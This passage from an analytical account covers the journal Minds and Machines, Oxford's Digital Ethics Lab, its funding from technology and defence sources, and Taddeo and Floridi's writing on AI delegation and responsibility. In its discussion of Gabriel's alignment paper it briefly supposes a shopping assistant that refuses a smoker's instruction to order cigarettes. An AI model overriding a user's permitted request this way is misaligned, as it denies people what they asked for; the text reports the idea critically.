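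In a paper in the same issue, Kyle Bogosian supposes that designers want a machine to act morally but do not know which moral theory is true. He adopts a proposal by the philosopher William MacAskill, in which the theories in effect vote on what to do, each weighted by how likely the agent thinks it is to be correct. Boddington and colleagues question the procedure because it assumes that there is a correct theory to find, which many moral philosophers deny, and because its mathematical style suits people who judge acts by their consequences better than those who believe in absolute prohibitions. They also suggest that a method for choosing between rival theories may belong to politics more than to morality.

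A similar idea is central to "Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment" (2020) by Iason Gabriel, a philosopher at DeepMind. Gabriel first asks what an AI system should be aligned with, since a person's instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values can all differ. Suppose a smoker who wants to quit tells a shopping assistant to order cigarettes. An assistant that follows instructions will order them. One that follows the smoker's considered preferences might ask first, and one that serves the smoker's interests might refuse, which many people would find intolerable in a machine. All three approaches leave out other people affected by the purchase. Gabriel therefore favours principles that combine several of these elements.

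People disagree about morality, however, so he thinks designers should look for principles that people with different beliefs could accept as fair, rather than work out which moral theory is true and build it in. He considers three ways of finding such principles: looking for values that different cultures already share, perhaps human rights; asking what people would choose if they did not know their own place in society; and combining people's actual views by voting or a similar procedure.

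These methods could give different answers, and choosing between them is itself a moral decision, so people will disagree about that choice too. The proposal can still be useful, because people who disagree about euthanasia often agree on the voting procedure a parliament should use to decide the matter. Gabriel's account also does not solve Bostrom's problem, since even perfectly fair principles would be of little use if developers could not get a capable system to follow them. Gabriel accepts that there is a technical problem, but argues that nobody can solve it separately from the moral one, because how engineers train a system may make some moral theories easier to build in than others.

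Alignment has remained a minor subject in the journal. None of the first 33 titles in the 2025 volume contains the word. However, Daniel Herrmann and Benjamin Levinstein's paper on when a language model can be said to have beliefs is relevant to alignment, as is one by Markus Langer and others on human oversight.

### What the journal publishes

dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 26*, an entry in a bibliography of computer science, lists the contents for 2016. Most of that volume belongs to Wheeler's time, since all the research papers in Taddeo's first issue had appeared online before her editorial did. researchr's *Minds and Machines* gives the first 33 items for 2025, in a volume that ran to at least 51. The table sorts the papers in both lists by the main subject of their titles. It omits book reviews, corrections, two personal tributes to Moor, who died in 2024, and Taddeo's own two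 pieces from 2016.

| Main subject | 2016 | 2025 (first 33 items) |
|---|---|---|
| Ethics, law, policy and society | 2 | 19 |
| Mind, cognition and persons | 5 | 7 |
| Rationality, probability and learning | 10 | 3 |
| Computation, logic and information | 5 | 1 |
| Total | 22 | 30 |

Special issues affect both columns. Eight of the ten papers on rationality in 2016 come from one special issue, and four of the papers on ethics in 2025 discuss Moor's ideas. Without those four, ethics and its neighbours still account for 15 of 26 papers. Some titles could go in more than one row, but no reasonable sorting would remove a difference this large. The 2025 papers deal with global justice, patients' autonomy, health apps and the environmental provisions of the EU's AI Act, while those of 2016 include a theorem about computationalism and a study of how people perceive layers of colour. The first three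 articles of 2026, listed in dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 36*, concern the AI Act, the effect of generative AI on human expression, and judges who work with AI.

Journal Metrics' *Minds and Machines*, which uses the open database OpenAlex, gives a more moderate picture. It assigns 47 of 150 works from 2021 to 2024 to the ethics and social impacts of AI. This was the largest topic, ahead of explainable AI with 14, but it made up less than a third of the total.

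The change was also gradual. All three special issues of 2018 were about computation, the brain or what a computer is. dblp's *Minds and Machines, Volume 34* lists several papers on the history of computing in the first issue of 2024, including one on Leibniz and a knitting machine.

The journal's description of itself changed later than its contents. An older version of its *Aims and scope* lists ten areas of focus, from "Machines and Mentality" to the ethical aspects of AI. It also encourages "strong stands on controversial issues", a phrase that goes back at least to Moor's editorship. The *Journal Information* page on the index MyHuiban still had the older list in July 2024. By December 2025, MyHuiban's *Minds and Machines* page had a new text, which drops the invitation to take strong stands and names digital ethics and the governance of AI as areas of focus. It also welcomes work on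 technology in domains "ranging from healthcare to defence". Defence is Taddeo's speciality, so it is reasonable to think she influenced the wording, though it largely describes what the journal was already publishing.

### Papers by colleagues

An editor who helps to run a research group will sometimes receive its papers. Of 45 pieces that *Minds and Machines* published online between June 2020 and October 2021, Floridi was an author of five, or one in nine, and Taddeo wrote one. Three of Floridi's five were commentaries, including a widely cited one with Massimo Chiriatti on GPT-3, which OpenAI had released in 2020. In the 2025 list, after he had left Oxford, he is an author of four of 32 pieces, or one in eight. Neither count includes corrections. That is a lot for one author in a journal of this size, but most of the contents came from elsewhere. His share is also a low estimate of the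 group's, because its members sometimes publish without him.

According to the text MyHuiban reproduces, all submissions go through double-blind review, in which authors and referees do not know one another's names. This gives some protection against favouritism, but referees in a small field can often guess who wrote a paper, and an editor may still know. Oxford's archive marks Taddeo's 2016 letter as peer reviewed but does not record who handled it.

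### The impact factor

A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations that its articles from the previous two years receive in a given year. The impact factor of *Minds and Machines* rose from 0.514 in 2016 to 7.4 in 2022. MyHuiban listed it as 4.2 in July 2024 and 3.4 in December 2025. Journal Metrics gives a score of 7.5 for 2026, but this is calculated from a different database and so does not show a recovery.

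The figure for 2016 is based on articles from 2014 and 2015, so it reflects Wheeler's last years. The figure for 2022 is based on articles from 2020 and 2021, when Taddeo was in charge and the journal published papers by Hagendorff and Gabriel and the commentary on GPT-3. OpenAlex counts only 87 works for those two years, so a single paper cited 100 times in 2022 would have raised the average by more than one point. The Hagendorff, Gabriel and GPT-3 papers all appeared in 2020 and so dropped out of the calculation for 2023, which probably explains much of the fall.

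Taddeo deserves some credit for accepting papers that many people went on to use. But interest in the ethics of AI was growing quickly, and a journal that had covered AI and philosophy since 1991 was well placed to benefit under almost any editor. The company that calculates impact factors also began counting citations from articles published online ahead of print, which raised many journals' impact factors around 2020. A fair test of her contribution would compare *Minds and Machines* with similar journals, such as *Ethics and Information Technology*, over the same years.

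## The Oxford Digital Ethics Lab and its successors, 2017 to 2026

The Oxford Internet Institute launched the Digital Ethics Lab on 17 May 2017. According to the launch statement (Oxford Internet Institute, 2017), the Lab would identify and enhance the benefits of digital innovation and try to avoid or reduce its risks. It would advise companies and governments as well as doing research. Its ultimate aim was to help design a better information society that is "open, pluralistic, tolerant, equitable, and just".

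The statement lists 23 subjects, including e-commerce, privacy, robotics, virtual reality and Taddeo's speciality, cyber conflicts. The list does not include the danger that people might lose control of advanced AI, which Nick Bostrom and his colleagues had been studying elsewhere in Oxford for years.

Floridi led the Lab and is the only member named in the launch statement. Taddeo was then a researcher at the institute and became a research fellow that October. Her profiles at Cyber Security Oxford, a university network, and at Saïd Business School call her the Lab's deputy director. The Women's Forum, a conference organiser, also gave her that title in 2021. Neither the launch statement nor these profiles call her a co-founder, so that claim would need better evidence.

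### The yearbooks

Taddeo and Floridi edited the Lab's yearbook series for Springer and left the individual volumes to younger members. *The 2018 Yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab*, edited by Carl Öhman and David Watson (2019), collects twelve chapters from the Lab. Thomas King reviews crimes that AI might make possible, and Josh Cowls sorts threats to privacy by whether they arise when an organisation collects data, analyses them or acts on the results. Öhman writes about the data people leave behind when they die, and Watson uses microeconomics to look for waste in the funding of very large scientific projects.

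In their introduction, Öhman and Watson describe the Lab's approach as "translational", a word they borrow from medicine, where researchers turn discoveries in biology into treatments. Translational ethics turns moral theory into guidelines for policymakers and designers. They argue that design matters because most tools suit some purposes better than others. Someone may find a good use for a bayonet, but its makers meant it for killing. If the same is true of digital products, ethicists should get involved before companies release them.

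In the chapter that defines digital ethics, Floridi, Corinne Cath and Taddeo keep the three axes of data ethics but add infrastructures to the third, alongside practices. Following the legal scholar Yochai Benkler, they divide the internet into content, the software that makes networks work together, and physical equipment such as cables. A government that wants to silence a website could order its owner to delete a page, interfere with the system that translates web addresses, or cut a cable. The engineers who write technical standards therefore affect what a censor can do.

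The chapter examines only two areas of application in detail, internet infrastructure (Cath's subject) and cyber conflicts (Taddeo's). The three authors say there are other areas, but the choice gave cyber conflict a prominent place in an account of the whole field. They repeat Taddeo's earlier worry about surveillance, and also warn that spending on cyber security could start an arms race and that it is unclear who is responsible for the actions of automated defences.

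Taddeo's own chapter continues her criticism of deterrence theory. In a note to *The Challenges of Cyber Deterrence*, she adds a qualification that her 2016 letter needed. A state may not have to identify its attackers to deter them by defence, which means making an attack too difficult to be worth trying.

Later volumes ranged even more widely. The publisher's description of the 2019 yearbook, reproduced on AbeBooks, mentions data ethics in the asylum process and automatic prayer bots. *The 2021 yearbook of the Digital Ethics Lab* (Mökander and Ziosi, 2022) put more emphasis on regulation. Its fifteen chapters include two on auditing AI, one on the European Union's proposed AI law and one on ethical principles for AI in national defence.

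Several of these editors made careers in the field. Öhman went to Uppsala University and Watson to King's College London. Jakob Mökander joined the Tony Blair Institute, a policy organisation. Jessica Morley, who edited the 2020 volume with Cowls, later worked with Floridi at Yale.

### Delegation and responsibility

The Lab's agenda reached many more readers through "How AI can be a force for good", a short article in *Science*. In it, Taddeo and Floridi (2018) concentrate on problems that arise because AI is a new form of agency, to which people can delegate tasks. They set aside problems such as consent and privacy, which AI may worsen but which would exist without it.

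They think delegating tasks to AI has large benefits. They report that AI can reduce diagnostic errors by 85 per cent in breast cancer patients and cut the average time needed to find and neutralise a cyber attack from 101 days to a few hours. They take the first figure from Wang and colleagues, who obtained it by combining a program's predictions with a pathologist's, so it is evidence more for working with AI than for delegating to it.

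Their example of harm is COMPAS, an American program that they describe as discriminating against African-American and Hispanic men in parole decisions. They infer that delegation requires human oversight, and that stepping in only after something has gone wrong is not enough. Developers also need ways to explain and predict what a system will do. But COMPAS only produces risk scores, and an official makes the decision. The case therefore suggests a further difficulty, since an official may be present and still defer to the program.

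Responsibility for what an AI system does is hard to assign because so many people contribute to it. Suppose a bank's program unjustly refuses a group of applicants. The developers followed normal practice, the firm that supplied the data did not know how the bank would use them, and the loan officer could not see how the program worked. Nobody intended the result, and perhaps nobody was careless. Taddeo and Floridi favour a "faultless" model, which holds everyone in such a system responsible, regardless of their intentions or control over the outcome. It resembles strict liability, under which a manufacturer that took every reasonable precaution may still have to pay for harm its product causes. They argue that the model encourages everyone involved to be careful.

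This works best for people who can change the outcome. Holding the loan officer responsible will not improve a program the officer cannot change. The model also seems unfair if responsibility implies blame. Taddeo and Floridi could reply that they mean a duty to prevent and repair harm, but they would then need to explain how to divide that duty. A court applying strict liability decides who pays and how much, whereas Taddeo and Floridi say only that the model distributes responsibility among designers, regulators and users.

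The article's other main concern is self-determination. AI systems that people hardly notice can learn their preferences and steer their choices, as targeted advertising does. Taddeo and Floridi accept that this influence can be good, for example when it helps people cooperate, but worry that it may weaken people's control over their own lives.

By contrast, they dismiss the "singularity debate", about machines that might rapidly surpass human intelligence, as "science fiction at best or an irresponsible distraction at worst", and attribute it to a mistaken definition of AI. But their own definition of AI, as a growing resource of "interactive, autonomous, self-learning agency", does not limit how capable that agency can become. Nor does it refute Bostrom's instrumental convergence thesis. A reader who accepts their definition could reasonably regard loss of control as an extreme case of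 the delegation problem they describe.

Floridi brought a similar view to policymaking. According to AlgorithmWatch's *No red lines*, he and the AI ethicist Virginia Dignum threatened to leave the European Commission's expert group on AI if its guidelines kept a passage on long-term risks. Only a footnote remained. Taddeo was not a member of that group, so her position on long-term risks has to be judged from the *Science* article.

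### Money from technology companies

Taddeo and Floridi disclosed in *Science* that they were members of the Partnership on AI, one of the initiatives the article praises. *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021) lists Google, Microsoft, Facebook, IBM and Amazon among the Partnership's founders. By then, journalists had begun to investigate money that such companies were giving to the institute.

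In a *New Statesman* report, *How Big Tech funds the debate on AI ethics*, Williams (2019) used freedom of information laws to find that Google had given the University of Oxford at least £17 million over about five years. Much of the money paid for technical research, but Google and its sister company DeepMind also supported work on AI ethics at the Oxford Internet Institute.

Williams's main example is a January 2017 paper in which Floridi, Sandra Wachter and Brent Mittelstadt argued that European data law gives people no right to an explanation of automated decisions about them. The three then received a Google grant for work on how to audit such decisions. The institute said the money paid for a workshop at Google. DeepMind later funded a project that Wachter led, and Williams found two relevant papers by Wachter and Mittelstadt that did not acknowledge DeepMind's support. The institute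 pointed to recent papers in which the two acknowledged this support and called for stricter regulation. It would not disclose the value of Google's individual grants.

The Google grant came after the 2017 paper, so it cannot have bought the paper's conclusion. The paper also described the missing right as a weakness that lawmakers could repair. The more serious objection to such funding is that a company can choose to support researchers whose conclusions already suit it, without having to change anyone's conclusions.

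Clarke, Williams and Swindels (2021), in *How Google quietly funds Europe's leading tech policy institutes*, reported that Floridi had received money from Google, DeepMind, Facebook, Tencent and Fujitsu. They quoted Tommaso Valletti, a former chief competition economist at the European Commission, as saying that such funding can influence "the kind of questions you ask yourself". EUobserver's *How Big Tech dominates EU's AI ethics group* (2022) reported that Google and Microsoft funded the Lab, and that Floridi had declared money from Google and Facebook for a paper on AI principles that he published while advising the Commission. Mohamed Abdalla told EUobserver that money need not change anyone's views to have an effect, because academics critical of technology companies are less likely to apply for posts those companies fund.

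Abdalla and Abdalla had developed the argument by comparing technology companies with the tobacco industry. American tobacco companies set up a research council that spent more than $130 million, much of it on good science. Most of the money went to work unrelated to the health effects of smoking, and some went to projects seeking other causes of lung cancer, such as keeping pet birds. Even if every paper had been honest, the literature as a whole would still have misled people. Abdalla and Abdalla do not claim that technology companies intend anything similar. Documents from litigation exposed the tobacco companies' motives, and nobody has comparable documents about the Lab.

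Floridi told EUobserver that he did all his research and advisory work "with full academic freedom and without influence from funders". The institute's director, Victoria Nash, told Clarke and colleagues that outside funding did not compromise the integrity of research and that many of its staff and students were strong critics of technology firms. These replies address the charge that money changes conclusions, but researchers with full freedom can still owe their posts to the questions they were already inclined to ask. The institute answered this concern better by saying that most of its research funding came from research councils, charities and foundations, since researchers with several sources of money can more easily pursue a question that one company dislikes.

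The Lab's own publications give the critics mixed support. Mökander and Ziosi's yearbook has a chapter on the dominance of two app stores, a subject Google would be unlikely to choose. The critics could make more of how the Lab described its task. Taddeo's *Digital Ethics to Shape Digital Innovation* (2018) used the heading "Too much ethics" for the European Parliament amendments that she and Floridi had called over-rigid in 2016, and "Too little ethics" for the failed care.data programme. The idea that ethics can go too far would suit a technology company. But Taddeo and Floridi had held this view before the Lab existed, so the Lab's funding did not produce it. Company money also does not readily explain why the Lab neglected loss of control, since DeepMind had its own researchers working on the problem.

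None of the three articles mentions Taddeo. She was deputy director of a Lab that reportedly took money from Google and Microsoft, but this does not show that either company paid for her own research. The European Internet Forum credits her with co-leading institute projects on digital well-being, recommender systems and the donation of medical data after death, but does not name their funders.

### Defence funding and outside posts

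From 2021 to 2025, Taddeo held the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) ethics fellowship at the Alan Turing Institute. Dstl, the research arm of the British Ministry of Defence, also funded a project she led on ethical principles for using AI in national security and defence. Her earlier funders included the NATO centre in Tallinn and a British research council. She represented Britain on a NATO team studying operational ethics from 2018 to 2020 and joined the ministry's ethics advisory panel on AI in 2021.

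The argument about selection applies to this money too, because a defence laboratory that pays for principles on the use of AI has already assumed that armed forces will use it. *How Can AI Be Deployed Ethically in the Defence Sector?*, an Oxford Internet Institute podcast with the retired general Sir Chris Deverell, covers why AI has been slow to spread through the world's armed forces. Its two guests also call for a public debate about acceptable risks. Working with the ministry gives Taddeo a chance to influence rules that an outside critic might never see, but it makes her a less independent judge of whether those rules are strict enough.

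Her Oxford Internet Institute page lists several other posts. She has advised Clearbox.AI since 2020 and joined the boards of the Italian Institute of Technology and the investment firm United Ventures in 2023. In 2025 she became a director of Intesa Sanpaolo, one of Italy's largest banks. This post is relevant to her academic work because finance is one of the high-risk domains in which she encourages doctoral proposals. Her integrity statement lists these posts but not her research funders, while Floridi's lists both.

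### Oxford and Yale

Floridi stopped directing the Lab before he left for Yale, and his departure was not what ended it. According to the Oxford Internet Institute's *Professor Luciano Floridi*, he was director until June 2021 and a professor in Oxford until July 2023. The Lab's name was still used after his directorship ended, on the 2021 yearbook and in EUobserver's report. Springer's *Book titles in this series* lists the next volume, edited by Francesca Mazzi, as *The 2022 Yearbook of the Digital Governance Research Group*. That group seems to have succeeded the Lab while Floridi was still in Oxford. Its yearbook stayed in the same series and covered smart cities, vaccine passports, and autonomous and cyber weapons.

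Floridi founded the Digital Ethics Center at Yale. Yale Daily News' *Yale establishes new Digital Ethics Center under Italian philosopher* reported that it began with a research team of five, three international fellows and two undergraduate assistants. Its early projects concerned chips that connect to the brain and national control of digital infrastructure. Floridi compared himself to a town dentist who tells people to floss before it is too late. The center's stated aim, to enhance the benefits of digital innovation while reducing its risks, is almost the same as the Lab's.

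Taddeo became a professor in September 2023, two months after Floridi left, and leads the Digital Ethics and Defence Technologies research group. The Oxford Internet Institute lists a doctoral student in the group who works on responses to disinformation, and a research assistant on her defence AI project studies politically motivated hackers. Her group has a narrower focus than the Lab had, while Floridi's center at Yale has kept the Lab's breadth. The division is not strict, since the center has run workshops with the university's security studies programme and Taddeo's institute page lists a general course on digital ethics.

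The two also continued to edit together. Wiley published their *Companion to Digital Ethics* in 2025, nine years after Taddeo's anthology with Keith Miller. The anthology had "information technologies" in its title, whereas the *Companion* presents digital ethics as a field with its own reference work.

Taddeo's main publication on conflict in this period is *The Ethics of Artificial Intelligence in Defence* (2024), which the institute calls the first systematic philosophical treatment of its subject. The book extends her earlier work on cyber conflict to intelligence analysis and autonomous weapons, and returns to who is responsible when people delegate a task to AI. In a 2022 paper, Taddeo and Alexander Blanchard had argued that nobody can foresee everything an autonomous weapon will do, so people can take moral responsibility for one only through a "moral gambit", in which they accept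 responsibility in advance for results they did not predict. This is more demanding than the faultless model of 2018 because particular people must accept the responsibility as their own, although their doing so does not make the weapon safer for civilians near its target.
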